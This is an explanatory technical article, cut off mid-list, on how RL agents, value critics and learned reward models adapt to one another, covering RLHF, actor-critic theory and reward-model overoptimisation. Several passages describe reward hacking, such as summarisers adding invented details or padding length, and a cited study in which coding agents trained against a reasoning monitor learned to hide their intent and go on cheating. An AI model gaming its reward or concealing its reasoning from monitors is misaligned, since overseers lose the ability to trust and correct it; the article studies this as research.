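# Co-adaptation of agent, critic and goals in reinforcement learning systems

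## Agents, critics, reward models and goals: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher scores. The classic theory treats the scoring rule as a fixed part of the world. In many current systems, especially those that train language models, the score comes from a second learned model, which engineers retrain as the agent changes, often on the agent's own outputs. This is called co-adaptation, in which two or more learning parts adjust to each other's current state. The objective can then move during training, towards what the designers want or away from it.

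### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that keeps a room near 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One possible policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

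A room at 65°F earns nothing now, whatever the heater does, so the agent has to take later rewards into account. The return adds them up:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its current policy. Suppose the room warms or cools by one degree per step and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the policy above, a room at 68°F stays in the rewarded band for good, so $V(68) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A room at 65°F takes three unrewarded steps to reach 68°F, so $V(65) = 0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

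The program does not know these values at the start and has to learn them. In the actor-critic arrangement, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the value critic, holds the current estimate of $V$. After each action the program computes the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The program makes an action more likely when $\delta$ is positive, meaning that the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely when $\delta$ is negative. It also uses $\delta$ to move the critic's estimate for the old state towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Switching the heater off at 65°F lets the room fall to 64°F, where $V = 6.56$, so $\delta = 0.9 \times 6.56 - 7.29 = -1.39$. Switching it on gives $\delta = 0$ because the result matches the critic's prediction.

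Even this small system has two learning parts that depend on each other. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic estimates returns under a particular policy, so every change in the actor leaves those estimates slightly out of date. The reward, however, does not change, because learning has no effect on which temperatures count as comfortable.

### Learning the reward from people

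Nobody has such a formula for a good summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words). Their summarising assistant will be the running example.

They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on human-written examples until it does the task passably. They then show human labellers pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their answers. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. In the terms used for the thermostat, the state is the post and the action is the entire summary. The reward arrives once, at the end, and is not discounted.

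The second step rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives, for a post $x$ and summaries $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

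Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the summary the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

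The third step maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the agent's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the agent from before this step. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty. In the summarisation work, the penalty subtracted from each summary's score was $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, with $\beta = 0.05$. A summary that has become twenty times more probable than under the reference model therefore loses about 0.15 points.

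The penalty discourages the agent from writing the same kind of summary every time, and it keeps the outputs close to the text in the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores become unreliable on text far from that data, and further training can raise the scores while true performance falls, which is called overoptimisation. Human ratings cost too much for large studies of the effect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) followed earlier work in replacing human raters with a gold reward model, a larger fixed model whose scores are treated as the truth within the experiment. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models being tested had at most 1.3 billion.

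Stiennon and colleagues optimised the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much a single update can gain by changing the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value critic with a baseline computed from a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update therefore favours outputs with above-average rewards.

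### What "critic" and "goal" can mean

Researchers use the word "critic" for components that do quite different jobs, which causes confusion. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the "critic model" that GRPO does not need is the value critic. In Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, the value critic estimates from a half-written summary the score that the finished one will get. The reward model gives the finished summary its score, and so determines what counts as good during training. An error in the reward model therefore changes the training target, while an error in the value critic makes learning slower or noisier. The two are easy to confuse because Stiennon and colleagues initialised the value critic with the reward model's parameters. They then diverged as PPO updated the value critic but not the reward model.

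A critique model is a language model that describes what is wrong with an output and may also score it. The simplest method needs no new training. As Lambert describes it, engineers give an existing language model a question, two answers and instructions for judging, then ask for a short explanation and a verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) reports that written critiques can make scoring less dependent on surface features, but warns that a model can reach the right score by unsound reasoning. "Evaluator" means anything that supplies the training signal, whether a reward model, a judge, a critique model or a programmatic test.

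"Goal" can mean the intended objective or the proxy reward. The intended objective is what the designers want, which here is a short text that conveys the post faithfully to someone who has not read it. No part of the system measures this directly. The agent instead trains on the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two the proxy gap.

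Both the human judgments and the reward model contribute to that gap. On a subset of comparisons, the labellers in the summarisation project agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the human judgments were noisy. The reward model added a bias towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version in 76.4% of cases, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher in only 62.6%.

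A behavioural goal is the goal that best describes what a trained agent does, including in situations outside its training. The trained summariser tended to write close to the upper length limit. "Convey the post" and "fill the available space" both fit that pattern to some extent, and a test with a much higher limit might show which fits better. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, so length alone did not explain the preference. When an agent performs well in training but pursues a different goal elsewhere, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

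### Which parts learn

The summarisation project could train its reward model and agent in repeated rounds. Labellers compared summaries from several sources, including the current agent, the initial model and the human references. The reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, and the agent then trained on the reward model's scores. The new agent could supply summaries for the next batch of comparisons, so its outputs became training data for the reward model. This repeated cycle is called iterated RLHF.

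Stiennon and colleagues also worried that the labellers' standards might drift over the months. To check, they included a comparison between baseline and reference summaries in most batches. The rate at which labellers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

Other set-ups keep more of the system fixed. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning with tools, takes its reward from a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty. The table compares four common arrangements.

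| Set-up | Agent | Value critic | Source of reward | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic in a fixed environment, such as the thermostat | learns | learns | fixed rule | none |
| RLHF with PPO, one round | learns | learns | reward model, frozen during this step | frozen |
| GRPO with a programmatic test | learns | none | fixed test | frozen, or absent as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* |
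| Iterated RLHF | learns | learns with PPO, none with GRPO | reward model, retrained between rounds | frozen within a round; *DeepSeekMath* resets it each round |

The source of reward itself learns only in the last row. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as training goes on, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current agent. Its iterative version of GRPO therefore continues training the reward model on new sets built from the agent's latest samples, with 10% of historical data mixed in. It also makes the current agent the new reference model. The KL penalty then limits how far the agent moves within each round, but its total distance from the original model can keep growing.

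### Shared blind spots or smaller gaps

In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking, in which an agent raises its proxy reward at the expense of the intended objective, to three interacting forces. The first is objective compression. A single score cannot capture everything people care about, so a faithful summary and a fluent but invented one may receive the same score. The second is optimisation amplification, in which training pushes the agent towards such cases because high scores are easier to get there. The third is evaluator-policy co-adaptation, a repeating cycle in which engineers repair the evaluator and the agent adapts to the repaired version. Wang and colleagues claim that the evaluator and the agent often develop the same blind spots, which then persist.

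The same survey also describes the opposite hope, that an evaluator that keeps learning from the agent's current outputs should stay reliable on them. A frozen evaluator becomes less reliable as those outputs drift away from its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides evidence for this. Its method, which retrains the reward model as the agent changes, reached a higher gold score than PPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty.

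The Bradley-Terry loss shows how either outcome could happen. Suppose the summariser has learned to add confident, invented details because they raise its score. If the next batch pairs such a summary with an accurate one and the labellers catch the invention, the loss on that pair is large and retraining corrects the reward model. If the labellers miss it, retraining reinforces the error. If every summary in the batch contains a similar invention, the comparisons provide little information about it, because whatever it adds to both scores cancels in the difference. Including samples from older models and human references, as the summarisation project did, gives some protection against this last case.

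The two studies that Wang and colleagues cite do not fully support the word "often". By their account, Wolf and colleagues found that refreshing the reward model can reduce overoptimisation, but only under particular choices of update and data. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading a coding agent's written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only its actions. Once the monitor became part of the training signal, however, agents could learn to hide their intent and go on cheating. This is a serious warning about agents adapting to a monitor, but it does not establish how often two learning parts settle on a common error.

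The survey describes a system called URPO in which self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, so human preference data remained necessary. Another method, APO, trains the reward model and the agent as opponents in the hope that competition will expose the gaps. It does not need new human labels at every step.

We need evidence to tell when retraining an evaluator closes its gaps and when it only moves them to places where neither the agent nor the evaluator can detect them. The answer probably depends largely on external checks, which are signals such as unit tests, known answers or fresh human labels that neither of them can change during training.

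## Actor and value critic learning together under a fixed reward

When the reward is fixed, as it is for the thermostat or within one round of RLHF, only the actor and the value critic adapt to each other. This is the simplest kind of co-adaptation and has the most developed theory, because theorists can ask exactly when the actor and critic converge and how good the resulting policy is.

### One actor-critic step

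*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies the textbook version, in which the actor and critic both update after every action. The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Each state has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(s)$, called features, and the critic is linear, so it estimates the state's value as the weighted sum $V_\omega(s) = \phi(s)^\top \omega$. Training the critic changes only the weights $\omega$. For the thermostat, there could be one feature per temperature, and each weight would then be the estimated value of that temperature.

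Performance $J(\theta)$ here means the average reward per step in the long run. The temporal-difference error therefore has no discount factor and instead subtracts a running estimate $\eta$ of the average reward:

$$\delta = (r_t - \eta) + V_\omega(s_{t+1}) - V_\omega(s_t)$$

The same error then drives both updates, with step size $\beta$ for the critic and $\alpha$ for the actor:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \beta\,\delta\,\phi(s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

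The first formula is temporal-difference learning, which trains one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate (bootstrapping). The gradient in the second formula is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. If the critic's values were exact, $\delta$ would on average equal the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The actor would then follow the true gradient of $J$.

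The critic's values are rarely exact during training, because the actor and critic keep changing each other's learning problem. Suppose that the thermostat's actor at first never heats, and that the critic has learned the correct values for this policy, which are 1 at 68°F, where the actor earns a single reward before the room cools out of the band, and 0 at every lower temperature. The actor now starts heating whenever the room is below 70°F. The correct values rise to 10 at 68°F and 9 at 67°F. The first step from 67°F to 68°F produces a discounted error of only $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, a tenth of the true gap of 9, because the critic's target uses its own outdated estimate for 68°F. A step from 66°F to 67°F produces an error of zero, so the actor receives no credit for heating at 66°F until the critic raises its estimate for 67°F.

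### A worked example with two numbers

How much harm the delay does depends on the step sizes. Let the actor be a single number $\theta$ with performance $-\theta^2/2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. The true gradient is $-\theta$. The actor has no access to it and follows the critic's estimate $w$, which moves towards $-\theta$ at rate $b$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + a\,w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + b\,(-\theta_t - w_t)$$

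This leaves out noise, and the critic estimates the gradient directly instead of estimating values, but the mutual dependence is the same.

With $b = 1$ and $a = 1.5$, the critic's estimate is the exact gradient from one step earlier. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $w = -1$, the actor's parameter $\theta$ takes the values $-0.5$, $-2$, $-1.25$, $1.75$ and $3.625$, and its swings keep growing by about 22% per step. The delay alone causes this divergence, since with the current gradient the same step size would give $-0.5$, $0.25$, $-0.125$ and so on towards zero.

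The general behaviour follows from the eigenvalues of the update, the factors by which its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{b}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{b\,(b - 4a)}$$

When $b < 4a$, the square root is imaginary and the pair rotates around the solution. With $a = b = 0.1$, it spirals in, and its distance from the solution shrinks by about 4.6% per step. From the same starting point, $\theta$ crosses zero after about 12 steps, overshoots to roughly $-0.34$ and then turns back toward zero. When $b \geq 4a$, the root is real and, with small steps, the oscillation disappears. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, the pair converges without oscillating but takes about 61 steps to halve its distance, compared with 15 for the spiral.

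For any $b$ up to 1, the pair converges as long as $a$ is below 1, whereas exact gradient steps converge for any $a$ below 2. In this small system, the ratio of the two rates determines whether the pair oscillates, but convergence depends on the size of the actor's step.

### The two-timescale argument

The classical theory removes the difficulty by making the critic learn much faster than the actor. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analysed the general case of two noisy updates where one changes much faster than the other, and *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) applied the idea to actor-critic learning. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) then studied algorithms with a linear critic trained by temporal differences.

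The argument uses step sizes that change over time, $\alpha_t$ for the actor and $\beta_t$ for the critic, and that meet three conditions. Each sequence must sum to infinity, so that neither part stops before converging. The squares of each sequence must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio $\alpha_t/\beta_t$ must shrink to zero. For example, $\alpha_t = 1/(1+t)$ and $\beta_t = 1/(1+t)^{0.6}$ satisfy all three conditions. With these choices, the actor's step size is about 250 times smaller than the critic's after a million steps.

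The actor then changes so slowly relative to the critic that $\theta$ is nearly constant during the critic's updates. For a fixed $\theta$, the critic's average update is proportional to $A_\theta\,\omega + c_\theta$, where the matrix $A_\theta$ and the vector $c_\theta$ depend only on the policy and the environment. Under suitable conditions on $A_\theta$, the critic's weights $\omega$ converge to the point $\omega^*(\theta)$ where this expression is zero. Because the weights stay close to $\omega^*(\theta)$ as the actor changes, the actor follows an almost correct gradient.

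The remaining error can be estimated from the two step sizes. Wu and colleagues prove that $\omega^*(\theta)$ shifts by at most a constant times the actor's movement, so each actor step moves the critic's target by an amount of order $\alpha$. Each critic step closes a fraction of order $\beta$ of the gap between the critic and its target. The two effects balance when the gap is of order $\alpha/\beta$. In the worked example with $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, this ratio is 10%, and $w$ ends up overestimating the true gradient by about 13%.

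Even a fully converged critic can give the actor a wrong gradient if its features are too crude. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that the features should span a set of directions determined by the actor's parameterisation. Many of the critic's errors are harmless, provided they do not change the gradient in a direction in which the actor can move.

The actor can also learn faster than the critic. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) swaps the two learning rates and still proves convergence for a table of states and actions. A fast critic makes the algorithm work like policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it, while a fast actor makes it work like value iteration, which keeps choosing the best action according to current estimates. Analyses of retrained reward models use a related leader-follower idea.

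### How many samples it takes

The classical results describe what happens as training goes on forever. Wu and colleagues asked how long it takes, with $\alpha_t$ proportional to $(1+t)^{-\sigma}$ and $\beta_t$ proportional to $(1+t)^{-\nu}$. They proved that the smallest expected squared gradient up to step $t$ is at most of order

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}} + t^{-(1-\sigma)} + t^{-\nu}\log t + t^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}$$

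The first term is the error of the best possible linear critic, which training cannot remove. The second grows if the actor's steps shrink too quickly, the third comes from noise in the critic, and the last is the square of the lag $\alpha/\beta$. Choosing $\sigma = 3/5$ and $\nu = 2/5$ makes the last three shrink at the same rate, about $t^{-0.4}$. Ignoring logarithms and the first term, reducing the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples. In earlier analyses where the critic started afresh for every new policy, it took on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$. Keeping the old estimates takes far fewer samples because the policy has usually changed only slightly.

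These guarantees require strong assumptions. Rewards and features must be bounded, and small changes in $\theta$ must produce small changes in the policy. Under every policy, the influence of the starting state must decay at a geometric rate. The matrix $A_\theta$ must also be negative definite for every policy, which guarantees that the critic's average update moves the weights towards a single solution. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, point out that conditions of this type fail even for a plain table with one weight per state. With average rewards, the condition fails because adding the same constant to every weight leaves every temporal-difference error unchanged, so there is no single solution.

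Practitioners more often keep the two step sizes in a fixed ratio. Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, showed that this can also work, and that it needs only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples under similar assumptions. Without a growing separation between the step sizes, they could not treat the critic as converged, so they bounded the errors in the average-reward estimate, the critic and the policy gradient in terms of one another and solved the resulting inequalities together. If the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's stays below a problem-dependent threshold, all three errors shrink to a floor set by the linear critic's approximation error.

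The faster rate may come with a weaker stability guarantee. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), which reaches $\epsilon^{-2}$ while keeping the timescales apart, cites earlier work for the claim that the single-timescale method lacks a guarantee of long-run stability with probability one. This claim is compatible with Chen and Zhao's faster rate, because they bound average errors over a run of fixed length.

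An average can also hide a few disastrous runs. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, address this with a bound that holds at all times after some step $n_0$. With probability at least $1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$, the distance from the actor's parameters to their ideal values $\theta^*$ satisfies

$$\|\theta_k-\theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{n_0^{3/4}}{k\sqrt{\epsilon_2}} + \frac{1+\log^{1/4}(1/\epsilon_1)}{n_0^{1/4}}\right) \quad \text{for all } k \ge n_0$$

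The first part fades as training continues. The second does not depend on $k$, and halving it requires an $n_0$ sixteen times as large. To get a distance to the optimum, Panda and Bhatnagar need to assume that performance is strongly concave in $\theta$, meaning that it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere. The worked example has this property, but reinforcement learning objectives in general do not. Their experiments on CartPole, FrozenLake and Blackjack are only a weak check, because they took $\theta^*$ to be the average endpoint of long runs of the same algorithm. The experiments could show steady progress towards that point even if the algorithm had settled on a mediocre policy.

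### Stationary points and best policies

Wu and colleagues, like Chen and Zhao, prove only that learning reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. That point may be the best policy, but it may also be a local peak or a plateau where no small change improves the policy.

Stronger results exist for special problems such as the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Two-Timescale Actor-Critic for Solving Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that the actor comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible cost after about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples. In this problem, a linear critic with the right features is exact. The objective also has a property called gradient domination, which bounds a policy's distance from the best performance in terms of the size of the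 gradient, so a policy with a nearly zero gradient must be nearly optimal.

Gradient domination also holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, if the starting states cover the whole environment and the policy never drops the best actions entirely. But the earlier rates get worse in this setting, because the shortfall in return is at most proportional to the gradient, while the earlier theorems bound the gradient's square. A shortfall of $\epsilon$ therefore requires a squared gradient of about $\epsilon^2$, and $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples become $\epsilon^{-4}$. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026) reduced this to $\epsilon^{-2}$ in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, which matches a known lower limit for any algorithm. They found that the bottleneck was noise in the critic. Their critic smooths its updates with a form of momentum and draws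 its training samples from a buffer of recent experience. The worst-case guarantee requires the buffer to hold a fixed share of all the samples so far, so its memory use grows throughout training.

Hamza and Chen reach the same rate, up to logarithms, with much weaker assumptions. They require only that some policy can eventually get from any state to any other, and the algorithm does not need to know which one. Their guarantee covers the final policy of the run, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound covers only the best policy during the run. But Hamza and Chen's guarantee too applies only to finite tables.

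Most modern critics are neural networks, which few of these theorems cover. *Neural Actor--Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) lists some exceptions, including a 2024 analysis by Gaur and colleagues for continuous states and actions. All of these theorems also concern the training environment, and in a new environment the actor and critic may disagree.

### When bootstrapping diverges

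Practitioners often want to reuse old data because new data cost too much or are dangerous to collect, as in medicine or autonomous driving. Learning about one policy from data that another policy produced is called off-policy learning. Combining it with bootstrapping and an approximate critic can make the critic's value estimates grow without limit.

A textbook example needs only two states. The critic has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The first state leads to the second, after which the episode ends. An update on the first step gives

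$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big(1 + \beta(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If the data contain only this step, $w$ grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. An agent that learned from its own complete episodes would also update on the second step, which multiplies $w$ by 0.6 and more than cancels the growth. The negative definiteness assumption is meant to rule out cases like the first.

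One remedy is to reweight the data. In the algorithm of Hamza and Chen, the critic can multiply its estimate for the next state and action by the current policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. If the current policy takes an action 90% of the time and the old one took it 10% of the time, the weight is 9. Such large weights can make the estimates unbounded, so the proof has to control them. The critic can instead average over all possible next actions, which is easier to analyse but takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Neither method changes which states the data cover, so neither would help in the two-state example. Hamza and Chen avoid that problem by giving each state-action pair its own table entry.

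### Overestimated values and twin critics

Another failure comes from choosing actions by noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently wrong by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is $+1$ three times out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high. Bootstrapping carries this excess back to earlier states. If every step added the same error, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bias $B$ would satisfy $B = 0.9(B + 0.5)$, which gives $B = 4.5$.

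In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses actions and learns to favour those the critic rates highly. Some of those ratings are too high by mistake, so the critic's errors are concentrated in the actions the actor chooses. New experience of those actions can correct the critic, but a fixed set of old data may not include them.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted to deep networks in 2015, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. If the two sets had independent errors, the average bias in the example would be zero. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed training twin critics and using the lower of their two estimates as the target. In the example, if the first critic chooses the action and the errors are independent, this changes the average bias from $+0.5$ to $-0.25$. Underestimating is usually safer than overestimating,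 because the actor does not favor actions whose values are too low, although it may neglect good ones.

Both methods rely on the errors in their two value estimates being independent, but twin critics normally learn from the same experience and targets. If both overrate an action for the same reason, the lower estimate is also too high.

### Target networks and stale targets

Bootstrapping also creates a feedback loop within the critic, since an update that raises one estimate may raise the target for the next. A target network interrupts this loop. It is a delayed copy of the critic used only to compute targets, while the current version, called the online network, keeps learning. A hard update overwrites the copy with the online network every $K$ steps. A soft update moves the copy a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the online network at every step. With $\tau = 0.01$, the copy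 closes half of a gap in about 69 steps.

This is another separation of timescales, this time inside the critic, but it does not prevent every instability. In the two-state example with $K = 10$, the weight still diverges, though more slowly, growing by a factor of 1.52 between copies compared with 2.16 over ten ordinary updates.

The delay also means that the critic learns from outdated targets. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this cost without refreshing the copy more often. For each stored transition they compute the temporal-difference error twice, as $\delta$ with the online network's target and as $\bar\delta$ with the delayed one. The alignment score is 1 if both errors have the same sign and the delayed one is smaller. Otherwise it is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

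$$\frac{|\delta|}{|\delta| + |\delta - \bar\delta|}$$

Suppose the current estimate is 5 and the online target is 8, so $\delta = 3$. A delayed target of 7 gives a smaller step in the same direction and scores 1. A delayed target of 11 overshoots the online target and scores 0.5. A delayed target of 3 gives a step in the opposite direction and scores 0.375. The program draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores.

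Pleiss and colleagues added this filter to two standard algorithms without retuning them, and ran each task with five random seeds. Deep Q-networks, which learn action values and have no separate actor, improved on all four small Atari-style games. Soft actor-critic, which trains an actor and a critic with soft target updates, improved on five of six simulated robot tasks. The filter requires some additional computation to score the larger batches.

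Their theoretical explanation is less secure than these results. It assumes that an update is more likely to be useful if it agrees with the one the next target network would propose. If 60% of updates are useful and the two proposals are independent, those that agree are useful 69% of the time. But the paper's formula also includes a correlation between the proposals. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 63%. At 1 it is 60%, so agreement adds nothing, which contradicts the paper's claim of a strict gain for every correlation from 0 to 1. Some correlation is likely, because successive target networks are copies of the same critic at different ages.

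## Retraining the reward model on the agent's own outputs

A frozen reward model becomes unreliable once the agent writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It scores some of these answers too highly, and training reinforces them, much as an actor comes to favour the actions its critic overrates. These errors persist because a frozen reward model cannot learn from new experience as a value critic can.

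The resulting overoptimisation is hard to detect during training because the reward keeps rising. According to the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the agent may write longer, more confident answers that help nobody, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly, and the decline shows up in separate evaluations.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave this failure its standard description in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model in place of human raters, trained agents against smaller frozen reward models, and tracked the gold score as each agent moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the agent and the initial model. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fits the curve

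$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the slope of the curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 2.72$, where the gold score has risen by about 1.36. At $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} = 7.39$ the whole gain is gone, and an agent that trains further ends up worse than it began. The KL divergence itself is 7.4 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural) at the peak and 54.6 nats where the gain disappears. The proxy reward can rise the whole way, so tracking it doesn't reveal when the peak has passed.

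*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured optimisation by KL divergence mainly because earlier work had done so, as one of its authors explained in an online discussion of the paper.

Gao and colleagues found that larger agents began with higher gold scores and gained less from training, but peaked at about the same KL divergence and developed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty let the agent earn more proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so it offered little benefit over stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

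More preference data generally helps, but the 2022 experiments produced no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate budgets. The distinction matters for retraining because retraining changes both the data and how far the agent diverges.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same shape of curve for methods that train the agent on preference pairs without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They measured true performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the agent's answers to those in the dataset, and the formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a well-known shortcut to high scores, did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

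### Ensembles of reward models

Engineers can make a frozen evaluator harder to exploit by training several reward models and combining their scores. Coste and colleagues usually trained five on the same data from 46,000 prompts. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

They compared three ways of combining the scores. Mean optimisation averages them, and worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

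$$R_{\mathrm{UWO}} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose all five models give an accurate summary 1 point. Four of them give a summary with invented details 0.5, and the fifth gives it 4. The inaccurate one ranks higher by mean score, 1.2 to 1. The accurate one ranks higher by lowest score, 1 to 0.5, and by the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1 to 0.22.

In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the agent unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but optimising the ensemble's mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models,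 ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Both conservative rules reduced it, but they prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

An ensemble, like twin critics, helps only where its members make different errors. The five models share a base model and a dataset, so if the labels consistently favour a bad habit, all five will probably learn it. The ensemble also has no data on the new kinds of answers the agent writes during training.

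### Iterated RLHF step by step

Iterated RLHF supplies that data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace its popularity to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, who turned to repeated rounds because their reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers, where they had little data. Wolf and colleagues write the procedure in a general form. Round $k$ goes as follows:

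1. The agent from the previous round writes two answers to each prompt. In the first round, this is the initial model.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair, which produces a new preference dataset.
3. Engineers decide which preference data to keep. They can use only the newest dataset, pool all $k$ datasets, or draw a sample from all of them that is no larger than one dataset.
4. They train a new reward model on this data, starting from the same base checkpoint every time.
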